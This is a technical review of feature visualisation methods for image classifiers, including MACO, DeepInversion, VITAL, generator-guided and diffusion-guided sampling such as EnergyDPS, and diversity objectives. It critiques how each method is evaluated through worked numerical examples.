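Because MACO gives each wave its natural strength, it can bury the pattern that a unit responds to. The stripe unit from earlier computes w·x with w = (1, −1, 1, −1). Suppose that photographs contain a wave four pixels long with an amplitude of 1, and stripes with an amplitude of only 0.25. MACO can shift the stripes until they line up with the filter, which gives an activation of 1, but it can't strengthen them. The longer wave does not affect this unit at all, so the search leaves it wherever the random start put it. One possible result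 is

(0.96, 0.46, −0.46, −0.96)

which looks like a smooth fade from light to dark. Pure stripes of the same norm would give an activation of 3. The picture has a perfectly natural spectrum, and almost everything visible in it is irrelevant to the unit. The transparency mask would not help, since the gradient has the same size at all four pixels. Several runs from different starts would help, because the fade would move and the stripes would not.

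Fel and colleagues accept that a natural spectrum can hide a spurious feature, and recommend using MACO alongside other evidence. Their website shows each visualisation of a ResNet50 concept beside the parts of real photographs that best match the concept. They also tested MACO's images on people and got better results than with the Fourier method.

Some traits specific to a network still show under the constraint. In MACO's images for a ViT, Fel and colleagues noticed phantom objects, which they interpret as a sign that the network ignores hue. They attribute this insensitivity to the altered images that such networks are typically trained on. Changing the hue of photographs and watching the class scores would test whether the network ignores hue.

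### Matching activations inside the network

You can't tell from a spectrum whether the picture has eyes or fur. The network's activations are a richer description, and some networks store a summary of their activations from training. *Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) uses this summary in a method called DeepInversion. The aim is to train a small network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher, when the teacher's training images are unavailable. DeepInversion generates substitute images for the student from the teacher alone.

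The method relies on batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations and keep a running mean and variance for each channel during training. DeepInversion starts a batch of images from noise and minimises

L = L_class + R_image + α Σ ( ‖μₗ − μ̂ₗ‖ + ‖σₗ² − σ̂ₗ²‖ )

L_class is low when the teacher assigns each image to its intended class, and R_image is a small penalty on total variation and extreme pixel values. The sum runs over the layers. In layer l, μₗ and σₗ² are the channel means and variances over the batch of synthetic images, and the hatted symbols are the values stored from training.

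Yin and colleagues evaluated the synthetic images by training a student network, a ResNet-18, on them alone and testing it on real photographs. The teacher, a ResNet-34, was 95.42% accurate on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes.

| Terms used to make the images | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class only | 13.61% |
| Class and image penalties | 29.98% |
| Class, image penalties and stored statistics | 91.43% |

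Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The last row is better evidence than a good FID, because the student could classify photographs only if the synthetic images contained information that also applies to photographs. The stored statistics are the same for all ten classes, so whatever makes an image a cat rather than a dog must come through the teacher's class score. But the test evaluates the images as a collection, so it does not show that any one image explains its class unit.

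DeepInversion does not work on networks without batch normalisation, such as vision transformers. Means and variances are also a crude summary of a channel's activations. Suppose a channel has ten positions. In one image its activation is 12 at one position and 2 at the other nine, and in another it is 6 at five positions and 0 at the rest. Both have a mean of 3 and a variance of 9, so DeepInversion can't distinguish them by this channel, even though the feature stands out in one place in the first image and fills half of the second.

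Research on style transfer had found the same limit. *In the light of feature distributions* (Kalischek, Wegner and Schindler, 2021) showed that most methods match the distributions of a network's activations only partially, and that a closer match reproduces an artist's style better. Matching distributions may also carry a risk for feature visualisation, because a distribution records how strongly and how often a feature appears but not where.

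### How VITAL works

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) goes further than DeepInversion by matching the full distribution of each channel's activations. Its search tries to give the image the same activations in earlier layers as a set of reference photographs, regardless of where those activations occur, instead of maximising the unit's activation.

For each channel, the program sorts the activations of every reference photograph and averages the sorted lists. Suppose the result for a channel with four positions is (0, 1, 3, 9), and the current image has the activations (3, 9, 1, 4). The program gives each position the reference value of the same rank. The lowest activation, 1, gets the target 0, and the next, 3, gets the target 1. The full list of targets is (1, 9, 0, 3), and the loss for the channel is the mean squared difference:

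(2² + 0² + 1² + 1²) / 4 = 1.5

The search sums these losses over several layers and minimises the total by gradient descent, with jitter, a transparency mask and small penalties on total variation and pixel values. Sorting gives a large loss in the ten-position example, so the method penalises images in which a feature repeats more often than it does in photographs.

For a class score, Görgün and colleagues use 50 random training photographs of the class as references. For a unit inside the network, they cut photographs into patches and use the patches that activate the unit most.

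Such patches also contain things that only happen to appear alongside what the unit detects. If the animals whose ears activate a unit usually stand on grass, the patches contain grass, and matching them would put grass into the picture. For inner units, Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply every activation by its relevance to the unit before matching. They compute relevance by layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the unit's activation and divides it among the activations of earlier layers according to their contributions. If the grass channel contributes nothing to the ear unit, its weighted activations are zero for the references, so matching them does not push the search towards drawing grass.

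### VITAL's scores

Görgün and colleagues used each method to make three images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They measured how often the network under study assigned an image to its class, and how often CLIP did so when choosing among the class names. They computed the FID from the activations of the network under study. The table gives the results for ResNet50.

| Images | Correct by ResNet50 | FID | Correct by CLIP |
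|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.30% | 422.44 | 6.73% |
| MACO | 29.43% | 360.74 | 12.87% |
| DeepInversion | 100.00% | 35.76 | 29.90% |
| VITAL | 99.90% | 58.79 | 66.62% |
| Photographs that ResNet50 classifies correctly | – | – | 69.11% |

The Fourier method and MACO score poorly even on the network whose logits they maximise, because another class's logit can rise further, as with the hartebeest and the impala. For example, ResNet50 classified MACO's image of a Maltese dog as a silky terrier, with coral reef second. The accuracy therefore measures how specific an image is to its class, which maximising the logit alone does not optimise.

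The low scores may also partly reflect the settings. Fel and colleagues reported that six other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of MACO's images for ResNetV2, whereas here ResNet50 recognised only 29.43% of the images made for it. The two tests used different ResNets, software and image sizes. Image size alone can greatly affect the scores. When Görgün and colleagues increased it from 224 to 1,024 pixels, MACO's accuracy fell to 2.10% and its CLIP score to 1.60%, even though they found the larger images easier to read.

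Their results for inner units raise the same doubt. They compared the visualisations for 90 units of ResNet50 with the 50 photographs that activate each unit most. A randomly chosen visualisation activated the unit more than a randomly chosen one of these photographs 56% of the time for VITAL, 31% for the Fourier method and 26% for MACO. VITAL thus scored higher on activation than the other two methods, even though they maximise activation and it does not. In Xiao and Kreiman's experiment, by contrast, the optimised image activated the goldfish unit far more than any of 1.4 million photographs did. Either the constraints and transformations greatly reduced the activation that the two methods could reach, or the searches did not get close to the highest activation still possible.

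### From the scores to the unit

High accuracy on the network under study is easy to obtain and proves little. Plug-In Inversion, another method in the comparison, reached 100% accuracy on the network ConvNeXt, but CLIP recognised only 1.97% of its images. Görgün and colleagues found further evidence of this when they corrupted the reference set for ResNet50 with photographs from outside the class.

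| Photographs added from outside the class | Correct by ResNet50 | FID | Correct by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.90% | 58.79 | 66.62% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 72.73 | 61.03% |
| 10 | 99.83% | 86.73 | 56.20% |
| 20 | 99.93% | 113.30 | 47.30% |

ResNet50's accuracy did not fall as the references got worse. Görgün and colleagues read the table as a sign of stability, since even the most corrupted version did better than the older methods. But the table also shows that the images follow the references, and that we can't detect wrong references from the network's own classifications.

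VITAL directly optimises part of what the FID measures. For ResNet50, the FID uses the layer before the output, which consists of each channel's average over all positions in the last block. VITAL matches the sorted activations in that block, and a perfect match would give every channel the same average as in the references, so the first term of the FID would almost disappear. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that the score is aligned with their objective but point to the size of VITAL's lead. In a fairer test, they also used ResNet50's activations to score images made for ConvNeXt. VITAL's FID was then 88.63 and MACO's 369.64, compared with 3.92 and 62.55 when ConvNeXt's own activations were used. VITAL's lead shrinks from a factor of 16 to a factor of 4, so using the same network to make and score the images explains only part of it.

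The CLIP score is the most independent of the three, and Görgün and colleagues included it because the other two rely on the network under study. But it measures plausibility, meaning whether an image looks like its class. For the transformer ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised VITAL's images more often than real photographs (68.17% against 64.78%), as one would expect of images that combine the typical features of 50 photographs.

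The most serious problem is that VITAL's loss for a class unit does not include the unit itself. Suppose someone changed only the last layer of ResNet50, so that its shark score depended on blue water instead of fins. The reference images would still be photographs labelled "shark", and the earlier layers would respond to them as before. From the same starting point, VITAL would produce the same picture, with the same FID and CLIP score. The change would affect activation maximisation, because its gradient passes through the last layer, and DeepInversion, because its loss includes a class term. VITAL's class images show which features the earlier layers detect in photographs of a class, but the class unit may use only some of them.

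Weighting by relevance would bring the unit back in, and Görgün and colleagues tried it. With relevance, the picture for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, showed only the cap and the colour of its spores. Without it, the picture showed a whole mushroom. They describe this as a trade-off between human interpretability and faithfulness to the model's exact reasoning, and argue that people need the stem and other parts to recognise the object. Leaving relevance out is reasonable if the picture should be easy to recognise, but they also used plain activations for the class images in their main comparison, so the impressive scores belong to the version they consider less faithful.

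The objection is weaker for inner units, where both the patches and the relevance weights depend on the unit. But if one of these units also responds strongly to a pattern that no photograph in the collection contains, activation maximisation might find that pattern, while VITAL can't easily show it because it works from those photographs. The references help when a unit responds to several unrelated things. For a channel that responds to both burritos and the bodies of dogs, Görgün and colleagues grouped the patches and made a separate picture for each group, whereas MACO had produced one confusing mixture.

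Matching distributions also loses the arrangement of an image's parts, as work on style transfer would suggest. Görgün and colleagues report unrealistic structure in their pictures of a Persian cat and a husky, and trouble with complex objects such as ambulances.

They reply to such criticism that explainability research has no settled benchmarks, which is why they combined several scores with studies of human viewers. They also don't think a visualisation has to be photorealistic. Some of their pictures resemble paintings by Édouard Manet, and people can tell what a painting shows. They suggest that diffusion models could make the pictures more realistic, but warn that such models could also add artefacts and make the pictures less faithful to the network.

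## Image generators, and sampling instead of maximising

Görgün and colleagues worry that diffusion models could add artefacts, and the same concern applies to any image generator. A generator has learned from photographs what pictures usually look like, so it can fill an image with convincing detail even if the unit doesn't respond to it.

### Searching for a code instead of an image

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) ran gradient ascent on a generator's input codes, each made of 4,096 numbers. XDream later optimised such codes without gradients. To train the generator, its designers ran photographs through CaffeNet, recorded the 4,096 activations of a late layer, and had the generator rebuild each photograph from them. The training rewarded it for matching the photograph's pixels, for producing an image with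 similar activations, and for fooling a second network trained to tell its images from real photographs.

To visualise a unit, the search maximises

s(G(h)) − λ‖h‖

where h is the code and G(h) is the image. The gradient runs from the unit back through the image to the code, and both networks stay fixed. Nguyen and colleagues set λ to 0.005 and clipped every number in the code to the range that photographs typically produce, which improved the images substantially. A 227×227 colour image has 154,587 pixel values, so a search over 4,096 numbers can reach only a small part of all possible images.

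The results looked almost real and usually showed one whole object instead of scattered fragments. The fragments reappeared when the researchers used a generator that worked from the codes of a convolutional layer. The researchers suggest that each number in such a code affects only a small area, so the search adjusts every area without taking the overall layout into account. In a later layer, each number can affect the whole picture.

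They chose the settings by trying random ones and keeping those that gave the best-looking images. They also found no correlation between a unit's activation, which the search maximised, and how recognisable its picture was.

### Does the detail come from the unit?

A photograph of a lawn mower on grass is ambiguous in the same way as the earlier one of a bird on a branch. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if a synthetic image for the lawn mower unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. This inference is weak when a generator produces the image. If most mowers in the training photographs stood on grass, a code for a mower may produce grass even when the unit doesn't respond to grass.

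They tested whether their images show the unit's preferences or the generator's. They trained three networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and another 1,000 classes containing altered copies of the same photographs. For one network they cut each photograph into quarters and shuffled them, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. They kept the same generator, which had never been trained on altered photographs. For the ordinary classes it often produced coherent objects in natural colours, and for the altered classes it produced cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out details.

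A second experiment examined why some pictures did not show the object in a standard view, such as one with a school bus at the edge of the image. Only 2% of the training photographs in the school bus class showed a bus in a standard view. Nguyen and colleagues moved those standard-view photographs into a new class, did the same for four other classes, and trained a new network. The picture for the new bus class showed an entire bus with wheels and windows. The generator could therefore produce a whole bus, and the odd framing had come from what the original unit had learned.

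These are good tests of whether the unit strongly influences layout, colour and sharpness. They can't show that every detail comes from the unit, because every comparison used the same generator. If the generator added grass to every picture of a mower, the grass would appear in all the comparisons. Researchers also judged the pictures by eye.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared their generated images with the results of an existing occlusion method, which slides a patch across photographs and records where covering the image lowers the activation. For hidden units of a network that classifies scenes, the generated images mostly suggested the same features as the regions found by occlusion. One generated image provided new information, showing that a unit for television screens also responds to people on television. Occlusion could test the grass in a generated image directly, by covering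 it and measuring the activation again.

The generator also limits comparisons between networks. It produced its best pictures for CaffeNet, whose activations it had learned to invert, and worse ones for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, although both classify images more accurately than CaffeNet. The generator may be a poor match for the newer networks, or their depth may be the cause, since it can weaken the gradient. Either way, a blurry picture from ResNet-50 is poor evidence that its units have learned less definite features.

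### A penalty is a statement about likely images

Separate runs with this generator tended to produce nearly the same picture. All the images for "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, were close-ups on a green background. They resembled the nine photographs that activated the unit most, while other cardoon photographs varied much more. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, tried to get more variety by drawing samples from a probability distribution:

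p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

Here p(x) is the probability of the image x among natural images, called the prior, and p(y|x) is the probability that the network assigns to the class y. Each step of the search is

x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(y|x)/∂x + noise of size ε₃

The first term makes the image more ordinary, the second raises the network's score for the class, and the noise keeps the search from settling on one peak. Many earlier methods are special cases. Plain gradient ascent has only the second term. Shrinking all pixel values slightly at every step adds the first term for a Gaussian prior centred on zero, since the logarithm of that prior is −‖x‖²/2 plus a constant, which has gradient −x.

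For a better prior, the researchers used a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise of variance σ² from its input. If R(x) is its output, then

∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x)/σ²

so the change that the denoiser makes points towards more probable inputs. Suppose the data are single numbers from a standard normal distribution and σ² is 0.01. The best denoiser returns x/1.01, and the formula gives −0.99x, close to the true gradient of −x.

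The version with the best images applied this prior to the generator's codes and used almost no randomness. It set ε₁ to 10⁻⁵, ε₂ to 1 and the noise level, ε₃, to 10⁻¹⁷, which is too small to change the number 1 when added to it in double precision. Nguyen and colleagues say that proper sampling needs the noise, but they found that larger amounts often made the images worse. In practice, their method was close to maximisation with a learned penalty. They attribute the extra variety to the learned prior.

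The variety revealed more about some units. For a hidden unit of AlexNet that earlier work had identified as a face detector, the search found human faces, dog faces and things that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house. But the search did badly when the target was a captioning network and the caption mentioned people or giraffes, which were not categories in the generator's training set. The researchers also mention other possible causes, including weaknesses of the captioning network, so a failure like this is weak evidence about what the network under study has learned.

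Zhou and colleagues read hand-made penalties in the same way. Maximising s(x) − λR(x) gives the same image as maximising its exponential,

exp(s(x) − λR(x)) = exp(s(x)) · exp(−λR(x))

and the second factor acts as a prior. With total variation as the penalty and λ = 1, the earlier striped row, whose total variation was 7, is e⁶ or about 400 times less probable than the row with a single edge, whose total variation was 1. Few people would defend that as a description of photographs. A learned generator makes a better guess about likely images, but it plays the same part in the search as the penalty does.

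### The most probable image and a typical one

Even with a perfect prior, the most probable image can be unlike nearly all the images the distribution produces. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600 heads. Zhou and colleagues argue that activation maximisation has this problem because it looks for the peak, or mode, of a distribution over images.

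They use a normal distribution to show how large the difference can be. Suppose each of the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image follows a standard normal distribution, and the unit computes s(x) = w·x, where w has length 1. Multiplying the prior by exp(βs(x)) gives

exp(−‖x‖²/2 + βw·x)

which is, up to a constant, a normal distribution with the same spread and its centre at βw. For β = 10, the mode is 10w and has length 10. A sample is 10w plus standard normal noise, so its length is about √(150,528 + 100), or 388. Yet the mode has an activation of 10, and the samples have activations of about 10 too, with a standard deviation of 1. Zhou and colleagues prove that in d dimensions, the probability that a draw from the prior has less than half the typical length is at most exp(−9d/64), which here is exp(−21,168).

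The mode is not typical in this case, but it can still explain the unit well, because it is an exact picture of w, the pattern that the unit responds to. In a sample, that pattern contributes less than 0.1% of the squared length, and the rest is noise that doesn't affect the unit. Someone would have to average about 1,500 samples to reduce the noise to the strength of the pattern. Samples from a good model of photographs are easier to use, because people can look at several and notice, for example, that all of them contain a wheel. But they still need several samples, and a single typical image can explain a unit less well than an atypical one.

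A search also doesn't always end at the mode. If plain gradient ascent on this unit starts from a random draw from the prior and adds 10w in total, the result is exactly a sample from the shifted distribution. This works only because the unit is linear and the prior is normal, but it shows that the starting image and the stopping time matter here too. If the search instead included a penalty of ‖x‖²/2 and ran to convergence, the starting noise would shrink away and the search would end at the mode.

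### The smallest change to the distribution of photographs

Zhou and colleagues propose sampling from

q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 90% of photographs give a unit an activation of 0, 9% give it 1 and 1% give it 2. With β = 2.3, the exponential multiplies these shares by about 1, 10 and 100. After division by Z they become 32%, 32% and 36%, and the average activation rises from 0.11 to about 1.04. Strongly activating images become much more common, but none of the others disappears.

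The reason for choosing this formula is that q stays as close as possible to the natural images. Zhou and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(r‖p), which is the average of log(r/p) over samples from r and is zero only if r and p are the same. For any distribution r,

KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) + β E_r[s] − log Z

where E_r[s] is the average activation under r. Among distributions with the same average activation as q, the last two terms are equal, so the one closest to p is q itself.

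Collecting all photographs above a threshold activation, much like searching a dataset for the strongest examples, therefore can't get closer to p than Zhou and colleagues' formula does at the same average activation. They compared the two methods in a two-dimensional test with scores from 0 to 8, setting the average to 7 for both. The total variation distance from p was 0.62 with a threshold and 0.51 with their formula. This distance runs from 0 to 1 and is unrelated to the total variation penalty. The threshold version also changed about twice as much when they raised the required average slightly (0.035 against 0.019).

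The proof covers only strong activation, which the paper calls faithfulness, and closeness to natural images, a form of plausibility that the paper calls interpretability. It does not cover how the network processes the images or whether people learn anything from them.

Sampling also leaves the lawn mower problem unsolved. Suppose two numbers describe an image x, the amount of mower and the amount of grass. Both have variance 1, and their correlation depends on the photographs the generator learned from. If the prior is normal with covariance Σ and the unit computes w·x, the samples average βΣw, which is also the mode. The table gives these averages for β = 5.

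| What raises the activation | Generator with correlation 0.8 | Generator with correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mower only | Mower 5, grass 4 | Mower 5, grass 0.5 |
| Mower and grass equally | Mower 9, grass 9 | Mower 5.5, grass 5.5 |

The first generator produces images with plenty of grass even for a unit that doesn't respond to grass. These images correctly show that the photographs that activate the unit contain grass, since photographs of mowers do, but they wrongly suggest that the unit responds to it. Replacing the generator tests this, because the grass remains strong only if the unit responds to it. The two generators need different biases, as two trained on the same photographs would probably both add grass.

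### Guiding a diffusion model

To sample from q, Zhou and colleagues need a model of natural images, and they use a diffusion model. It learns to remove noise from photographs at many noise levels. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. Their method, EnergyDPS, adds the unit's gradient to this process. At step i, with the noisy image xᵢ, it does the following:

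1. The diffusion model estimates the finished image x̂₀ that lies behind the noise.
2. The program takes an ordinary denoising step from xᵢ, which includes some fresh random noise.
3. It runs x̂₀ through the network under study, calculates how a change to xᵢ would affect the activation, and adds that gradient:

xᵢ₋₁ = x′ + ζᵢ β ∂s(x̂₀)/∂xᵢ

Here x′ is the result of the ordinary step and ζᵢ is a step size. The diffusion model needs no further training, so the same model can be used for thousands of features.

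The method samples from q only approximately. An exact version would average exp(βs) over all the finished images that xᵢ could be a noisy version of, but EnergyDPS uses the activation for the single estimate x̂₀. Early in the run, x̂₀ is a blurry average of many possible images. If a unit responds strongly to a stripe on the left or on the right but only weakly to a faint blur of both, its activation on x̂₀ understates how strongly it could respond to the finished image. Zhou and colleagues say they trade exactness for generality. In their main experiments, they also switched the guidance off whenever the activation exceeded a set cap, which is not part of the formula for q.

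In *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025) guide a diffusion model's estimate of the finished image towards a complete list of activations in CLIP or ResNet-50, instead of raising one unit's activation. Comparing runs of such a method can also help identify what the generator contributed. If two runs match the list equally well but show different backgrounds, the list did not determine the background.

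*DiG-IN* (2023) optimises the initial noise and the instructions that the diffusion model receives at each step. This requires a gradient through the whole generating process, which is too large to keep in memory, so the program recomputes parts of it. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises features of a diffusion model itself and starts the search from an image that the same feature has already steered. Some of the final picture's content may therefore come from the starting image.

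### The comparison on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on a middle layer of DINOv3, an image network trained without labels. They trained a transcoder, a variant of a sparse autoencoder, to find features in that layer. Then they picked 100 features at random from those with high activations and tuned each method to roughly match the activation of the four ImageNet photographs that activated the feature most. They scored the quality of the resulting images with two automatic measures, QualiCLIP and NRQM, where higher is better.

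| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.4228 | 4.4869 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.3259 | 6.7460 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.5791 | 6.7821 |

EnergyDPS has a clear lead in QualiCLIP score, but its NRQM score is almost the same as that of DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt. The QualiCLIP lead was larger in an earlier layer (0.7187 against 0.4440 for MACO), but the scores were almost equal in a later one (0.4283 against 0.4274). Each EnergyDPS image took 96 seconds on a fast graphics processor, twice as long as MACO.

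Zhou and colleagues expand the name of their MACO baseline as "masked augmentation-consistency optimization" and describe a search over pixels, whereas Fel and colleagues' MACO fixes the strength of every frequency in the image and searches only the phases. If Zhou and colleagues' code matched their description, their baseline was a different method.

A larger problem is that both measures assess only the image, so a sharp photograph of the wrong thing would score well. One of the paper's own experiments shows how little we can learn about the unit from these scores. Zhou and colleagues replaced the diffusion model, which was trained on ImageNet, with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. They describe the features they show as candles, mesh, tennis and the like, so a face model should be badly suited to many of them. With the face model, the QualiCLIP score fell to 0.4790, still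 higher than MACO's or DiffExplainer's.

The researchers conclude from the swap that a narrow prior can distort the results, and that people should understand an explanation relative to the prior behind it. They report scores for the two generators. To learn which details belong to a feature, one would compare the two generators' pictures of it and keep what they share.

Zhou and colleagues come closer to such a test in another experiment, where they generated images for one feature while also pushing them, with varying strength, towards a text prompt about a great white shark. The activations hardly differed (16.8, 16.7, 17.7 and 16.1), but the pictures changed completely, and CLIP's measure of agreement with the prompt rose from about 4 to 41. Pushing the images towards a reference photograph had a similar effect. They take this as a warning against adding outside goals to a visualisation,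 because doing so can change the picture completely while the activation stays the same. But the diffusion model is also an outside influence. If a prompt can change nearly everything in the image at a fixed activation, the activation leaves most of the image undetermined, and the generator fills in the rest.

Stronger guidance moves the samples away from the generator's usual output. For one feature, the researchers measured the Kernel Inception Distance between guided and unguided samples. It was 29.7 at an average activation of 6.17 and 64.66 at 16.17, compared with 0.32 between two unguided sets. EnergyDPS therefore doesn't simply reproduce its prior. But the distance would grow whether the samples were concentrating on one kind of natural image or becoming unnatural, so it doesn't show which happened.

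Zhou and colleagues concede that a prior based on natural images may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural evidence that matters to the model. This is a serious limitation for anyone studying how a classifier responds to adversarial patterns.

### Searching through text prompts

Text-to-image diffusion models allow a simpler search in which only the prompt changes. *Diffexplainer* (2024) optimises a soft prompt, a set of vectors that take the place of word vectors but can have any values. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for actual words. Its loss is −n for a hidden unit with activation n and −log n for a class with probability n, so the method is meant for both.

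*Diffexplainer* argues that text can express a broader range of meanings than the visual patterns learned by older generators. It also puts "A texture of" or "A shape of" before the soft prompt, and interprets the results as showing which textures and shapes most influence the classifier. But these phrases steer the generator towards a texture or a shape whatever the unit responds to, so a texture that appears after "A texture of" doesn't show that the classifier relies on texture more than on shape.

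Zhou and colleagues object to relying on prompts because some features may correspond to a pattern that is hard to put into words, and then no prompt would produce the right images. They prove that, at the same required activation, the best distribution a prompt can produce is at least as far from the natural images as q is. They also prove that the difference between these two distances is at least the prompt distribution's divergence from q. The proof is sound, but it would hold for any restricted set of distributions and doesn't show whether the difference is large for a particular text-to-image model.

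*DiG-IN* supports the objection with a different argument, that writing a prompt for what activates a unit requires already knowing what activates it. This is a good reason not to write prompts by hand, but a weaker reason not to have a program search for them.

The experimental evidence is mixed. DiffExplainer's prompts could activate the features: its average activation was 15.34, close to EnergyDPS's 16.20, and it scored higher on one of the two features for which the paper gives separate scores (16.53 against 15.81). Zhou and colleagues object that the pictures often show something different from the ImageNet photographs that activate the features most, a comparison they made by eye. DEXTER reached an activation of only 1.4 where the other methods reached about 15, but that result comes from a single feature.

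Soft prompts are also less tied to language than the objection suggests. Zhou and colleagues ran DiffExplainer with five adjustable tokens and Stable Diffusion 1.5, which represents each token by 768 numbers. The search therefore adjusts 3,840 numbers, almost as many as the 4,096 in the generator codes of 2016, and most combinations of these numbers don't correspond to any words.

The two methods also used different diffusion models. The prompt search used Stable Diffusion, while EnergyDPS used a model trained on ImageNet, which also supplied the transcoder's training images and the photographs used for comparison. Zhou and colleagues call their test conservative because Stable Diffusion is the stronger image model. But a model trained on ImageNet may have an advantage when the reference photographs also come from ImageNet. Running both methods on Stable Diffusion, one searching through the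 prompt and the other guiding each denoising step, would show how much of the difference comes from the prompt.

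## What one strongly activating image can reveal about a unit

The methods so far all look for a better image of a unit, whether that means a higher activation, a closer resemblance to photographs or some of both. Even a search that always found the highest-scoring image would return only one of all possible inputs. How much that image explains depends on the unit.

Suppose two units each respond to both cats and cars. Let c be the amount of cat in an image and k the amount of car, neither below zero, with c² + k² = 1 to fix the size of the image. The first unit's activation is c + k. It is highest, at 1.41, when c = k = 0.71, so a perfect optimiser would produce a mixture of cat and car. The second unit's activation is the larger of c and 0.9k. It is highest, at 1, for a pure cat, and that image gives no sign that a pure car would reach 0.9.

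### Starting from different images

An imperfect optimiser can reveal more about the second unit. Gradient ascent from an image that is mostly car ends at the pure car, because no small change to the pure car increases the unit's activation. Multifaceted visualisation, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2016, relies on this. Its main purpose was to make a separate picture for each kind of input, or facet, but it was also the source of the averaged photographs that put a table under the milk can.

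For a class unit, they ran the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through CaffeNet and recorded 4,096 activations for each from a late layer. They compressed these to 50 numbers and then to a two-dimensional map on which similar photographs lie close together. A clustering algorithm divided the map into ten groups. For each group, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest its centre and started the search from that average. Using 1, 50, 100 or 200 photographs worked less well. For a hidden unit, which has no class label, they clustered the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activated it most.

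The pictures for "grocery store" included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and the front of a shop seen from the car park. Those for "bow tie" included cats wearing one. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that a random start does not determine which of these facets to draw, so different areas of the picture develop towards different facets. This could explain some of the fragments and odd colours in earlier visualisations.

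We can't infer how many facets a unit has from the number of pictures, because the algorithm makes ten groups whatever the unit responds to. Different pictures also don't always come from separate peaks in the unit's response. If a bell pepper unit ignores colour, its gradient won't change the colour of the starting image, so red and green starting images will lead to red and green peppers. It is useful to know that the unit responds to both colours, but this is one broad response rather than two.

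A perfect optimiser would defeat the method, since every start would lead to the same highest peak.

### Rewarding images for being different

The diversity term in *Feature Visualization* changes the objective, so it doesn't depend on the search getting stuck. The search optimises several images together and penalises them for resembling one another. To measure resemblance, it computes a Gram matrix for each image from the activations of a layer:

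Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ aᵢ(p) aⱼ(p)

Here aᵢ(p) is the activation of channel i at position p. The entry Gᵢⱼ is large if channels i and j are strongly active in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, moving a pattern across the image hardly changes the matrix, so the search gains little by shifting things around. With weight λ on the penalty, it maximises

Σₐ s(xₐ) − λ Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} cos(Gₐ, G_b)

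where the cosine treats each matrix as a long list of numbers and equals 1 when two lists are proportional.

The ordinary visualisation of one unit in a middle layer of GoogLeNet contained eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges. Olah and colleagues concluded that the unit mostly responds to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated it were broadly consistent with this, and included one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The first image did activate the unit strongly, but it was a mistake to assume that everything in it mattered.

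One unit responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars, which share no common theme like fur, and the diverse images showed all three.

However, the penalty can also add details that have nothing to do with the unit. Suppose two identical pictures of fur activate a fur channel by 2 at each of four positions and leave an eye channel at 0. Each picture's Gram matrix has entries (16, 0, 0, 0), and the cosine between the two matrices is 1. If the search adds an eye to one picture, with an activation of 2 at one position, that picture's entries become (16, 4, 4, 4) and the cosine falls to 0.92. This reduces the penalty even if the unit does not respond to eyes. Olah and colleagues saw unrelated eyes appear in some of their images.

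A smaller λ doesn't simply solve this. When activations can't be negative, the cosine lies between 0 and 1, and the formula counts each pair twice, so making two images completely different gains at most 2λ. If a unit's main peak is 10 and its second peak is 6, showing both instead of the main one twice lowers the total activation by 4, so the second peak appears only if λ is above 2. At that weight, adding the eye gains at least 0.33, so the search will add it unless the eye lowers the activation by more than that. A detail that all the diverse images share is therefore more trustworthy than one that appears in a single image.

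The penalty also doesn't separate facets the way a person would. For a unit that responds to balls, a person might want footballs in one picture and golf balls in another, but the penalty only requires the pictures to differ. Clustering photographs separates such cases more naturally, but it can't show facets that the photographs lack.

Even a complete set of a unit's activation peaks would not show what activates it more weakly. Zhou and colleagues used EnergyDPS, their method of guiding a diffusion model, to generate images for one feature at increasing activations. At low activations, the images mostly showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often without a clear ball. At high activations, they always showed a prominent tennis ball, while the surroundings varied more. The strongest image alone would suggest that the feature detects balls. Zhou and colleagues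 present this as a single illustrative case, so we can't tell from it how common such shifts are, and the diffusion model may have supplied some of the courts.

### Choosing a different unit

When a neuron mixes unrelated things, changing the target may help more than improving the search. Suppose a second neuron in the same layer as the cat-and-car neuron responds only to cats:

n₁ = c + k and n₂ = c

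The difference n₁ − n₂ equals k, which is a direction in the layer's activations. The optimiser that produced a mixed image for n₁ will produce an image of only a car for this direction.

Many researchers expect such mixing to be common. A layer may represent more features than it has neurons, which works as long as only a few of the features occur at once. Each neuron must then help represent several features, which is known as superposition, and a picture that shows only one of them is incomplete.

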